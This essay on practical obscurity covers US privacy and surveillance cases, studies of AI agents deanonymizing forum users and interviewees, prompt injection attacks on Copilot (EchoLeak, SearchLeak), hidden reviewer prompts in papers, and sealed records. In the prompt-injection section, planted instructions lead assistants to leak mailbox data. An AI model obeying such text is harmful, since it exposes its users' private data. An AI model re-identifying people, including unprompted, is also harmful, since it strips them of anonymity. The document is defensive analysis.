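Practical obscurity entered American law through a request for FBI files. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press wanted the criminal records, or "rap sheets", of the Medico brothers, whose family business a Pennsylvania commission had described as dominated by crime figures. The Reporters Committee, which sued, recounts that the FBI released the dead brothers' files but withheld the file of Charles Medico, the only surviving brother. Such sheets existed for some 24 million people, according to MTSU's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee For Freedom of the Press*.

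In 1989, the Supreme Court recognized a strong privacy interest in rap sheets, even though most of their entries were already public somewhere, in a court file or a police log. An appeals court had seen little privacy left to protect, but the Supreme Court reasoned that nobody would need the Freedom of Information Act to get the facts if they were freely available. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Protection Under the Supreme Court's Reporters Committee Decision* (1989) quotes the Court's description of a rap sheet as a compilation of "otherwise hard-to-obtain information", and its conclusion that the interest in keeping it obscure "will always be high". The department had just won the case and reads it broadly, but the quoted words leave little doubt about the Court's view.

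The Court also held that agencies must ignore who is asking and why. If an agency gives a file to a reporter who will read it once, it can't refuse the same file to a company that will load it into an AI agent. This makes agencies more cautious, because whenever they release anything they have to consider what the most thorough reader could do with it.

The ruling protects a compilation only while its holder can refuse requests for it. Courthouses and police stations went on showing people the original records, and the decision did not stop anyone from visiting them all, though in 1989 hardly anyone would have tried. Ardia explains in *Privacy and Court Records* that people long regarded the privacy harm from open court files as insignificant because so few would go to the trouble of collecting them, even though the files contain Social Security numbers and the names of sexual assault victims.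 Putting the files online removed much of the difficulty, and an agent that can search many court websites removes most of the rest.

### The price of following someone

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *United States v. Jones* (2012), after police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The majority based its decision on the police having physically attached the device to the car. But five justices, in two separate opinions, thought that tracking a car for that long violated people's expectations of privacy, even on public roads.

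Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for a month would have taken a large team, so police would have done it only in very important cases. Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, starting from an FBI agent's pay and benefits of about $50 an hour.

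| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $184,800 | $275 |
| One car with a radio beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| GPS device | $240 | $0.36 |
| Location data from a phone company (Sprint) | $30 | $0.04 |

The GPS figure covers four hours of agents' time to fit and remove the device, plus a $40 service fee. Nobody has to follow the car, so tracking it for a month costs no more than tracking it for a day.

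Bankston and Soltani drew on Surden's account of latent constraints to propose that judges find a violation of a reasonable expectation of privacy when a new surveillance technique costs a tenth or less of what the old one did. The rule fits the earlier cases fairly well. In the 1980s, the Court had allowed police to follow cars on public roads with beepers, which cut the cost by a bit more than half. GPS cut the remaining cost almost 300-fold.

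Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary. Because they compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, two successive generations that each cut the cost to a fifth would make surveillance 25 times cheaper without triggering the rule. The Court had also objected, in one of the beeper cases, that such reasoning treats efficient policing as unconstitutional. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome efficiency and object only to radical increases in police power without new legal limits.

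Their totals also leave out the cost of analyzing the data once police have it. That was a reasonable simplification for a single suspect. But for a police force with a month of coordinates on 10,000 people, the main remaining obstacle would have been the staff time needed to interpret the data, and AI agents can now do much of that work.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court extended protection to records that already existed. Prosecutors investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's phone records without a full warrant. According to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States*, the government conducts a search when it accesses phone records that provide "a comprehensive chronicle" of someone's past movements. The word "comprehensive" suggests that the amount of data mattered.

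In June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* made the amount of location data much less important. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union. They eventually received three names, along with about two hours of location data for Okello Chatrie. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the government argued *Carpenter* was different because two hours is so short. The majority replied that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities and that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". Alito, who had written in *Jones* that short tracking was acceptable, dissented.

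The new rule is easier for police to follow because they no longer have to guess how many days are too many. But it protects one kind of record and barely addresses profiles that police compile from court files, forum posts and property registers. It also restricts only the government. After the ruling, Don Bell of the Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Congress still needed to stop the government from buying such data from companies without a warrant.

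### Quotes taken by hand and by bot

Different laws apply to private companies that collect public information. The clearest statement that the amount collected can matter under these laws too comes from *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a case about life insurance prices. Compulife kept a database of insurers' premiums and let anyone look up quotes on a free website. A hacker working for its competitors used a bot to request every possible quote for two postcodes, collecting more than 43 million quotes in four days.

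The trial judge had reasoned that public quotes could not be trade secrets. The appeals court agreed that each quote was public and that anyone could take quotes by hand. But it held that the whole database could still be a secret, and that using a bot to take an "otherwise infeasible amount" of it might be improper. The court compared this with photographing a secret factory from the air. Compulife had invited the public to take as many quotes as people could manage, and had never needed to specify a limit.

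In 2024, the same court upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated Compulife's trade secrets. The decision helps companies that compile valuable data but does little for the people the data describes. Someone with court records in five counties owns no database, and so has no trade secret to defend. The argument about the bot would apply equally well to them, but they would need a different law to use it.

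### Naming people from scattered clues

People who post under a pseudonym rely on practical obscurity. They mention a city, a former employer and a hobby, each of which fits thousands of people, and trust that nobody will combine them. Researchers call recovering the name re-identification. The idea is old, but doing it used to require either neatly tabulated data or a patient investigator.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from summaries of their forum posts. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. An AI model summarised each user's posts and removed names, account handles and personal links before the agent tried to identify the user. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so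 90% of the names it gave were right. It gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

These people had chosen to make their identities public, and may have written more freely than someone with a reason to hide. Lermen and colleagues say their test profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". The agent would therefore probably achieve well below 67% on typical accounts.

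To find out which parts of the work AI had made easier, the researchers also built a separate system. It extracts identifying details from a person's posts, searches a large set of candidates for similar profiles, compares the closest ones to choose a match, and calibrates its confidence so that it can discard weak guesses. They used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles with accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they required 99% of its matches to be right, it found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of an older statistical method. The search stage alone found 4.4%, so most of the improvement came from comparing candidates closely, which previously took a person's judgement.

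People become easier to identify as they disclose more small details. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' posts between two sets of film forums and tried to match the halves using only the films discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find 9% of those matches at 90% precision. To do that, it could name someone wrongly for no more than about one unmatched account in a million. The test included only 5,000 unmatched accounts, far too few to show such a low error rate.

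People also publish interviews after removing the names. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular scientific works, using ordinary AI tools and a few prompts. Safeguards did not prevent this, because the work could be divided into tasks that each looked harmless. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33, though they had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

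Scientists who describe their published research are unusually easy to find. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) went through all 1,250 interviews and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. This figure is a minimum because it excludes matches they could not confirm. They then generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The best models identified between 47% and 48% of these people. A person's risk therefore depends heavily on how much information about them is already on the web.

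Older methods still do well when there is plenty of data. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They gave each method a few of a person's ratings, with the scores and dates slightly altered, and tested whether it could find that person among 1,000 users. With eight ratings, GPT-5 found the person 99.0% of the time and the older algorithm 98.3%.

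With only two ratings, GPT-5 identified 79.2% and the older method 56.0%. The second figure slightly understates the older method's performance, because the researchers had moved dates by up to 21 days but the algorithm accepted differences of only 14. When they allowed 21 days, it reached 60.2%. Claude 4.5 identified 53.3%, with results that varied widely between runs, so only GPT-5 had an advantage. The more general change is that less skill is required, since experts had designed the older algorithm for this one dataset, while the agents worked from plain instructions.

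An agent can also identify people when nobody has asked it to. Some tasks in a benchmark by Ko and colleagues were ordinary analyses of two related sets of records, and Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 such cases. An office worker who asked for a summary of anonymous staff complaints could receive the complainants' names and might find it hard to forget them.

Location data gives fewer clues than text, but the clues are very precise. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around their real homes and workplaces. An AI agent worked out where each phone was at night and during the working day, and converted those locations into addresses. It checked a public register to see whether the home was a house or a block of flats, then searched directories, company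 websites and social media for someone who matched both addresses.

The agent named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. The researchers had judged by hand that 25 of the 43 were identifiable, so the agent found 72% of those. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24, or about $5.35 per correct name. In a 2007 study they cite, a researcher used real GPS traces and an online phone directory to name about 5% of 172 drivers.

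The Swiss agent usually stopped when it reached a large block of flats, where many people share one address. This obscurity still protects people, at least until the agent has another clue, such as regular visits to a particular sports club. The simulated data contained no real leisure trips, so the test could not measure how much such trips would help the agent. Real data is also less tidy, which would make the agent's task harder.

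### The cost of 10,000 names

None of these studies paid human investigators to do the same work, so any comparison of costs needs assumptions. Lermen and colleagues say only that a person would need "hours" for each profile. One could assume that a profile takes four hours, that an investigator costs $50 an hour, the rate Bankston and Soltani calculated for an FBI agent, and that the investigator is as successful as the AI.

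| | AI agent | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per profile | $1 to $4 | $200 |
| Cost of 10,000 profiles | $10,000 to $40,000 | $2 million |
| Human working time | Setting up the system | 40,000 hours |

The agent is 50 to 200 times cheaper. If an investigator needed only two hours, the total would fall to $1 million, still 25 times the agent's highest cost. The one direct measurement that Thees and colleagues cite comes from an earlier study of a related task, inferring personal details from text, in which AI models were about 100 times cheaper than people and 240 times faster.

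If the 10,000 profiles were as easy as those in the Hacker News test, the agent would name about 6,700 people correctly and 740 wrongly. If they were more like the Anthropic interviews, perhaps 340 would be identifiable. Lermen and colleagues argue that an agent should not make more wrong guesses on difficult profiles than on easy ones, but with the same 740 wrong guesses, fewer than a third of the names would be right. The 740 people wrongly named would risk harassment or investigation over posts they never wrote.

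A careful user could have an investigator spend an hour checking each of the 1,080 names. That would add $54,000, bringing the total to at most $94,000, still less than 5% of the cost of doing everything by hand. A cheaper check is to have the model rate its confidence in each name. When Wen and Li kept only the names marked as high confidence, the share that were correct rose from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest models and settings with web search. The same filter worked badly for some other models.

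Few organisations would spend $2 million to identify everyone on a forum, but many could afford $40,000. The lower price is perhaps more worrying when the target is one person, because a stalker who would never have hired an investigator can afford $4, and can try again next month when the victim has posted more.

### Rules for single facts and rules for collections

Privacy rules often deal with one fact at a time. They forbid publishing a Social Security number or a diagnosis, or require a publisher to remove names before releasing a document. Such rules are easy to follow and check, but the remaining facts may identify the person just as well. Wen and Li took a sample of interviews that at least one model could identify and automatically masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified 85.3% of the interviews.

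Telling the agent to respect privacy worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already found it during its search. The user might not see the name, but anyone with access to the agent's logs could.

The European Union's data protection law instead treats data as personal if someone is reasonably likely to identify the individual by any available means. Thees and colleagues argue that cheap agents strengthen the case for applying the law to location data that brokers sell as anonymous. Under this test, an unchanged file can become personal data because identifying people has become cheaper. This is a sensible way to keep the law current as technology changes, but it comes too late for files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

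Other rules restrict the collection instead. In *Westbrook*, a California court refused to release Los Angeles's municipal court database, although the public could look up individual cases. Government Technology's *Judicial Records* quotes the judge as seeing "a qualitative difference" between looking up one case or person and obtaining the records in bulk. The rule works when a company that wants 100,000 records has to ask for the database. But an agent can make 100,000 separate requests, each of which looks like a permitted lookup, unless the court also limits the number of requests.

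An agent can search for one person when a user asks, combine what it finds and keep nothing afterwards, so it may not need to build a database. A law against holding compiled profiles would not cover this, and a regulator who inspected the operator's files might find none. An effective rule on compilation would have to cover linking facts to a named person, whether or not anybody stores the result.

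A rule against linking public facts would also have to say how much linking is too much. Judges have struggled with this since *Jones*, where Alito said only that police had crossed the line before the four-week mark. The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Bankston and Soltani quote, objects that people's expectations are a poor guide because few know how common surveillance is. A test based on the cost of surveillance avoids that problem, but somebody has to measure the costs again whenever prices fall.

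Some people would prefer a general right to obscurity, which would let individuals object when someone makes scattered facts about them easy to find. Europe has had a limited version since a 2014 court ruling against Google, which lets people ask a search engine to remove certain results for their name. The pages themselves stay online and can still appear in other searches, so removal works against a curious neighbour who types in the name, but less well against an agent that starts with a job, a town and a hobby.

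The strongest opposition comes from people who use public records to watch the government. Courthouse News Service, which reports on lawsuits across the United States, has been suing courts since 2008 for delaying or limiting access. In *Relativity*, its editor, Girdner (2025), calls practical obscurity an "ideology" that arose in reaction to the openness that digital records brought. Girdner points to France, where court rulings appear to be available only to members of the legal profession. The service sells news from court files and would lose business if they closed, but its objection has force because obscurity mainly stopped small newspapers and members of the public, never wealthy companies that could hire investigators.

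Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, agreed that the Medico file should be protected but did not want a blanket rule. He gave the example of a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud, whose rap sheet voters might have good reason to see. The majority preferred a clear rule for the whole category to judging each case separately. It also limited the public interest that counts under the Freedom of Information Act to information about how the government does its work.

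That distinction is harder to apply to court records because one file can describe both a private person and a public official. A researcher who wants to know whether a judge evicts some tenants more readily than others needs thousands of cases, and an agent could read them in a day. The researcher may not need the tenants' names, but an agent could still identify many of the tenants if their names were removed. A landlord could use the same files to refuse to rent to anyone who had ever been to court.

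## Text that people skip and agents read

Inattention also limits what can influence a worker. Office staff receive junk mail, legal footers, cookie notices and long threads quoted under two-line replies, and they read almost none of it. They never see some text, such as white words on a white page or programmers' comments in a website's code. An outsider who wants to direct a company's staff therefore has to write something they will notice, and people who notice an odd request tend to wonder who sent it.

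An agent usually reads the footer along with everything else. Software that prepares a document for a model often extracts the words and discards their colour and size, so an invisible sentence reaches the model in the same form as the title. An agent that works from screenshots would miss white text on a white background, as a person does, but it would still read the small print. Unless someone builds a filter, an agent does not ignore the text that a bored employee would.

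### Instructions hidden in the material

A clerk who reads "send me the customer list" in a forwarded letter knows that her manager did not write it. Telling the two sources apart is harder for a model, because its context holds the manager's request and the letter as one run of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system treats it as an instruction. Anthropic's July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5 gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's recent internal messages.

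Older software had a similar problem with attackers typing commands into web forms. Programmers largely solved it by restricting what each field would accept, such as only digits for an order number. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of one prompt injection, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that nobody can check ordinary language so strictly. Business email is full of legitimate requests, and a filter that removed them all would remove most of the useful content.

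An agent that obeys a stranger does limited harm if it has no access to private data or cannot send anything out. Willison (2025) calls the combination of private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An assistant that reads its user's files and incoming email has the first two from the start.

### EchoLeak

The attack that Reddy and Gujral studied worked against Microsoft's Copilot. Researchers at Aim Security built a working version in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed its servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

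A single email from outside the organisation was enough to start the attack, even if the employee who received it never opened it. The email contained no malware and was worded like an ordinary business request to the employee, so a filter designed to catch instructions to AI systems let it through.

Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material, retrieved the email along with internal documents, and followed the email's instructions. It put the most sensitive details from its context into its answer, in a form that the employee's software automatically sent to an outside server without anyone clicking on anything. The instructions also said not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

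Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection that could steal data from an AI product in commercial use. Willison was less surprised because he had seen the same pattern in a dozen products. The two views are compatible, since the thefts Willison describes required the victim to click a link and EchoLeak did not. EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a real organisation.

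The email got past all of Microsoft's explicit controls, including the filter on incoming text, a rule that removed outside links from answers and a list of approved websites. Before Copilot, the employee's lack of interest in a dull message from a stranger would probably have been enough protection. That protection disappeared without any change in permissions, because Copilot was supposed to read the mailbox.

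Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside text separate from internal documents and marking it as text the assistant may read but must never obey. Microsoft reportedly also let customers stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations. This is much like throwing away junk mail unopened, but an assistant that ignores outside email can't help much with a complaint that a customer emails.

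### SearchLeak and the end of a long link

A year later, the security company Varonis found another fault of this kind in the business version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how an attacker could send someone a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Clicking it opened Copilot's search page, and Copilot treated text in the link as the user's request. It searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an answer, and the information leaked before a safety check had finished. An attacker could have obtained security codes, meeting notes or salary files, depending on what the victim was allowed to open.

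The instructions in this case were in the long string of characters at the end of a web address, which few people read. Varonis advises users to inspect such links before clicking, but that would require them to read text they have always skipped. Varonis also recommends monitoring for suspicious links, which seems more likely to work.

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* rates the flaw as critical but scores it only 6.5, presumably in part because a person had to click. Microsoft has repaired it and recorded no attacks. Two of the three weaknesses involved were old kinds of web fault that had little to do with AI. But in both SearchLeak and EchoLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service that the security rules trusted, so repairing one product fault had not solved the general problem.

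### Stray words that nobody meant as commands

Text can direct an agent even when there is no attacker. An employee might paste in a relative's email to get help with a reply. If the email contains the words "remember this", the agent may save what follows. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, most agents saved information more readily when the text included such wording.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. A false note in persistent memory, such as a new phone number for the bank, could influence the agent's work long after someone had deleted the email it came from.

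### Notes to AI reviewers

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 academic preprints with hidden instructions to AI systems, from authors at 14 institutions in eight countries. One instruction was to "give a positive review only". The authors had used white or tiny type, so a human referee would have seen nothing odd. The instructions could work only if a referee gave the paper to an AI model, which many journals and conferences forbid.

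One author, a professor at Waseda University in Japan, defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers. A trap alone would have been fair, but an instruction to praise the paper also benefits whoever planted it. Another author, at KAIST in South Korea, admitted the text was inappropriate and said he would withdraw the paper.

The paper was due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's largest meetings. The conference's organisers ruled that hiding such a prompt was scientific misconduct, even though reviewers were not allowed to use AI. They compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong whether or not the reviewer may accept it. But they permitted hidden text whose only purpose was to detect AI use.

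For the 2026 conference, the organisers themselves hid instructions in the papers they sent to reviewers, telling any AI model to include particular phrases in its review. When those phrases turned up in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI, the organisers rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. The check catches only careless people, since anyone who knows about it can remove the hidden text or edit the review. It also works only as long as models follow instructions they find in documents, which AI companies are trying hard to prevent.

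### How often the attacks work now

AI companies measure their progress by attacking their own models. The table gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 when it could reason before acting. In each scenario, the attacker had many attempts to make the agent do something harmful. The safeguards include software that inspects incoming material for hidden instructions and, in the browser test, another program that blocked dangerous actions.

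| Task | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | No | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | 200 | Yes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | No | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | Yes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | No | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | Yes | 0% | 0 of 129 |

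A low success rate per attempt can mislead. In the coding tests with safeguards, fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded, but a persistent attacker still got through in a tenth of the scenarios. Anthropic describes the test conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker, who in real life seldom knows how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt.

The zero for browsing is impressive, but it does not rule out rare failures. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% of scenarios without any failures appearing in the test. The safeguards also matter more for some models than others. Browser attacks against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards and never with them, so a capable model isn't necessarily resistant on its own.

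These results are much better than those from early 2026. VentureBeat reports that in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test.

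OpenAI has made similar progress. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 0.21% of the time, down from 3.77% for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that Sol failed only about 0.05% of the time when the user typed the attack directly. Hidden instructions were therefore some 75 times as successful against Sol. These rates come from tests built to defeat the model, so they don't measure the odds of a break-in at a real company.

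Both companies also used attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan. Against Opus 5, 0.2% of attacks succeeded with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against GPT-6 Astra, 8.5% succeeded within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI used a larger set of attacks and tested Astra with safeguards, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on both sets, and the attacks succeeded 20.0% of the time on Anthropic's and 27.0% on OpenAI's. Opus 5 therefore failed a tenth as often as Sol, and Astra a little under a third as often, which suggests that Opus 5 was more resistant than Astra.

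All the Gray Swan attacks came from a fixed collection, and Anthropic warns that such tests can give "a false sense of security", because a model may learn to resist known attacks but remain vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Low success rates still matter when attacks cost almost nothing to send. If an attacker sent one hostile email to each of 5,000 employees whose agents read all their mail, a success rate of 0.2% would mean ten successes on average. The real number might be far lower, because Gray Swan's attacks had already worked on other models and a company would have safeguards. The successes would probably be concentrated in a few attacks. Employees differ in what they notice and believe, but 5,000 copies of one agent are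 likely to react to the same email in much the same way, so most attacks would fail completely and an occasional one might get into hundreds of mailboxes.

### What thorough reading catches

Inattention protects staff from text they never notice, but fraudsters have long known to write messages that get attention. People who ignore footers still pay false invoices that look real, and they hurry when a message seems to come from the chief executive. SearchLeak also depended on a person making the mistake of clicking.

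Inattention also helps fraudsters when people skip the part of a document that contains the warning. A tired manager may sign a 40-page contract without noticing a clause that renews it automatically for five years. An agent can find that clause in seconds, compare the bank details on every invoice with those on earlier ones, and report white text that a human reader would not see. Telling an agent to skip whatever people skip would lose these benefits. It is better to let the agent read everything but take instructions only from its user, and the falling failure rates suggest that training can bring models close to doing this.

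An agent that resists hidden instructions can still be misled by false information. Suppose a fraudster changes the account number on a supplier's invoice and adds, in tiny type, that the finance director approved the change on Monday. A filter that looks for commands may let this note through because it contains none. A clerk who noticed the new number would miss the note and might telephone the supplier, whereas an agent that noticed it would also read the note and might accept the explanation.

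## Records that expire and conversations that fade

Ignoring a footer protects a clerk as soon as a document arrives, but safeguards that depend on forgetting take months or years to work. Legislators pick a date after which an old conviction or unpaid debt no longer counts officially, and they leave private memories of it to fade. Conversations have even less formal protection. People speak freely in meetings partly because nobody will remember their exact words.

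### Rules with an end date

In England and Wales, most convictions become "spent" after a set period, and people can then usually leave them off a job application. For a prison sentence of a year or less, the period ends 12 months after the sentence does. American states more often seal a record, which closes it to the public, or expunge it, which in many states means destroying it. Credit bureaus in the US must generally stop reporting unpaid debts after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. Banks often pay senior staff who resign to stay at home for some months before they join a competitor (garden leave). Judges can postpone a trial until publicity about the case dies down.

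| Rule | What the rule does | What it leaves to forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Spent or sealed conviction | Limits official disclosure and lets the person leave it off most applications | What neighbours, former employers and owners of old copies know |
| Time limit in credit reporting | Stops credit bureaus from reporting old debts | What lenders saw in earlier reports |
| Garden leave | Keeps the employee away from the old office and the new one | The prices and plans in the employee's head |
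| Postponed trial | Changes the date | What potential jurors read about the case |

The US Supreme Court relied openly on forgetting in *Patton v. Yount* (1984). It upheld a murder conviction from a retrial held about four years after a first trial that had received heavy local publicity. The Court wrote, "That time soothes and erases is a perfectly natural phenomenon." A juror with an AI assistant could now recover the old coverage in seconds. Judges already forbid jurors to research their cases, but an assistant might mention a notorious murder to a juror who asked only for directions to the street where it happened.

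### An old conviction in a saved file

Court News Ohio describes a retired man who went back to work to help pay for his daughter's college. Three days into his training, the company fired him because it had found a sealed court record of marijuana possession from more than 15 years earlier.

About 94% of employers and 90% of landlords in the US run criminal checks, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Zombie Records* (2022). Many buy them from screening companies, which copy court databases or buy copies from data brokers. When a court seals a case, it changes its own database but not the copies. Brokers often say they report expunged cases because they don't know about the expungement, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Ants under the refrigerator*. An industry group similarly told The Markup (2020) that its members leave out sealed records "if they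 know" about the sealing. If a company replaces its copy once a year, a newly sealed case stays in it for six months on average, and longer if the company buys from a broker that is also slow to update.

This safeguard was therefore failing before AI agents arrived, though its failures could be noticed. Reporting an expunged case can violate the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the person whose record it was can dispute the report. But they must start the dispute themselves, according to the Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Commercial Background Checks*, and by then they may have lost the job.

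An agent with an old copy of a report can defeat the rule even when no screening company makes an error. Suppose a property manager ordered a check on an applicant in 2023 that correctly listed a conviction. A court sealed the record in 2025, and she applies again in 2027. The clerk who read the first report has forgotten it, and a new check comes back clean. But the manager's agent still has the first report and ranks her below the other applicants because of it. The sealing order changed the official record but not the manager's copy, so its protection depended partly on the clerk forgetting. Unless the state bars landlords from considering sealed convictions, the manager may have broken no rule by keeping the report. US law does require landlords to tell applicants when a screening report counted against them, but this manager may not know that the old report did.

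Reynolds, in *The 'paradox' of publicly available data*, points out that expungement laws don't govern data brokers, and that many American privacy laws exclude information that was lawfully public. Reynolds suggests that this exclusion should end when the official record closes. Private copies would then have the same end date as the record, although someone would still have to tell their owners that it had closed.

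### What a departing employee can still look up

Six months of garden leave protects an employer because a departing sales director forgets much of what she knew about its customers, and some of what she remembers goes out of date. The written rule requires only that she stay away from work. Forgetting is fastest at the start, as in the experiments with nonsense syllables, so the later months of leave may help more because prices change than because her memory fades.

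Now suppose that her personal AI account saved details of her work before she resigned. On her first morning at the competitor, she asks it which of her old customers have contracts ending that autumn. Some of the prices it gives her are out of date, but the contract dates are as accurate as they were six months earlier. She has complied fully with the terms of her leave. Her confidentiality agreement probably forbids her to use the answer, but her old employer has to discover the breach and sue, which garden leave was supposed to make unnecessary. A longer leave would cost more in salary and make only the prices less useful.

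### Jurors told to disregard evidence

Institutions sometimes assume that people will forget things they in fact remember. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, such as an improperly obtained confession, the judge usually tells them to disregard it, and the trial continues as if they had never heard it.

In *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2006), Steblay, Hosch and colleagues pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and the judge's instruction to disregard it did not remove the effect. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible.

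Later work has mostly agreed. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2024), Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara found in two studies that the standard instruction did not significantly change the odds of a not-guilty verdict. The finding is limited, because the inadmissible evidence may not have influenced the jurors in the first place, leaving the instruction nothing to undo. Other methods of helping jurors set evidence aside showed early promise.

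The wording of the instruction may matter less than judges hope. In *Inadmissible Evidence and Juror Verdicts*, mock jurors watched a video of a simulated trial for robbery and murder. The judge stressed the defendant's right to a fair process to some jurors and the need for an accurate verdict to others, but the difference had no effect. Inadmissible evidence in the defendant's favour still made jurors less likely to convict.

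Jurors may even forget the instruction but remember the evidence. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation* tested a judge's warning about false information that jurors might hear from each other. The warning reduced neither their memory errors nor the false information's influence on their decisions. Only 6.5% mentioned the warning when they summarised the judge's instructions, and 25% said they did not remember receiving it. All of these studies used mock jurors, who know that nobody will go to prison. Real jurors may try harder to forget, but they may not be able to.

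Telling an agent to ignore a sealed conviction may work no better. In the tests of stored memories described earlier, irrelevant memories distorted most models' answers. But an operator, unlike a judge, can remove the text before the agent decides. This works only if nothing derived from the text, such as a low rating in a summary, stays behind.

### The right to erasure

European law replaced some of this forgetting with an explicit right. In 1998, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices that Mario Costeja González's property would be auctioned to pay social security debts. Readers would soon have forgotten them, and anyone who wanted to find them again would have had to go through old newspapers. But more than a decade later, a Google search for Costeja's name still returned the notices, although he had settled the matter long before.

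His complaint led to *Google Spain*, the 2014 ruling on search results mentioned earlier. The EU's highest court decided that he could have the links removed even though the newspaper had published the notices lawfully. People can ask for such "delisting" when information has become inadequate, irrelevant or excessive given the time that has passed. They don't have to show harm. The search engine must weigh the request against the public's interest in the information, which is greater when the person is in public life.

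Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a broader right to erasure. An organisation must erase personal data on request if, for example, it no longer needs the data for its original purpose, or the person withdraws the consent it relied on. If the organisation has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who use the data about the request. The right has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal duties, research and legal claims.

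This duty improves on a sealing order because it covers private organisations as well as courts and credit bureaus, and it applies equally to an agent's files and paper files. If the property manager were in Europe, the applicant could ask the company to erase the 2023 report. The GDPR also has no general exclusion for public information, unlike the American laws that Reynolds criticises.

But she would have to know that the company had kept the report, because erasure usually begins with a request to a particular organisation. The GDPR also exempts individuals who use data for purely personal or household purposes, so an acquaintance's agent could keep the same information. In 2019, the EU court ruled that European law did not require Google to delist links worldwide. Costeja's own case made his debts widely known, so the right did little to keep them obscure.

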